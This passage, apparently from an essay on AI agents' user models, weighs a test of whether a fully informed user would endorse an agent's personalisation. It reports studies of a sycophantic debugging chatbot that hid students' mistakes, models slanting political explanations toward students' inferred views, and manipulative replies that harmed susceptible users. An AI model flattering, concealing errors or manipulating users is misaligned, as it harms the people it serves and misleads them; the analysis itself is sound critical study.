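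The test gives the right answer in several of the earlier cases. A meat eater who knew why the grill had disappeared from the list would object. The students in the debugging study would presumably have objected had they known that the sycophantic chatbot hid their mistakes, even though they rated it as highly as the honest one. Satisfaction is not enough, because the students did not know how the sycophantic chatbot had harmed them.

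Applying the test is harder, because somebody has to predict what the informed user would say. If the agent makes this prediction, it will rely on the user model it is supposed to be testing. An agent that is 99% sure its user is vegetarian will be nearly sure that the user would endorse a vegetarian restaurant. The test is more useful to the user or an outside auditor, but only if they can see the belief and what the agent did with it.

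It is also unclear how much a fully informed user is supposed to know. A student who knew exactly what was wrong with the program would not need a chatbot. If the student knew only that the chatbot tended to agree with them, they might still choose it because they found it encouraging. Someone who asks for advice after a quarrel might likewise say they want an assistant that takes their side. Under this test, sycophancy would then be acceptable as long as the user had chosen it knowingly.

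People can also endorse personalisation that is bad for others. In Jain and colleagues' study of student conversations, the models also explained political topics to the students. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved closer to the student's views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. A liberal and a conservative might each be happy with an explanation that suited them, even after learning how the model had produced it, but they would come away with different accounts of the same policy. Similarly, in the dinner example, the user's approval does not settle whether the agent may use what it has learned about the client.

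Manipulation causes a different problem, because it can change what the user endorses. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the susceptible users approved of the replies that harmed them, so asking people for approval afterwards would miss some of the worst cases. An agent could instead ask in advance, for example, whether it should point out mistakes even when the user seems sure. It would have to ask again from time to time, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

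Asking users in advance whether they agree with a rule also fails to check the agent's beliefs about them. The dinner agent's user may sincerely agree that an agent should not send vegetarians to steakhouses. They would still get the wrong restaurant on Friday, because the agent mistakenly believes they are vegetarian and nobody asked them whether they eat meat.
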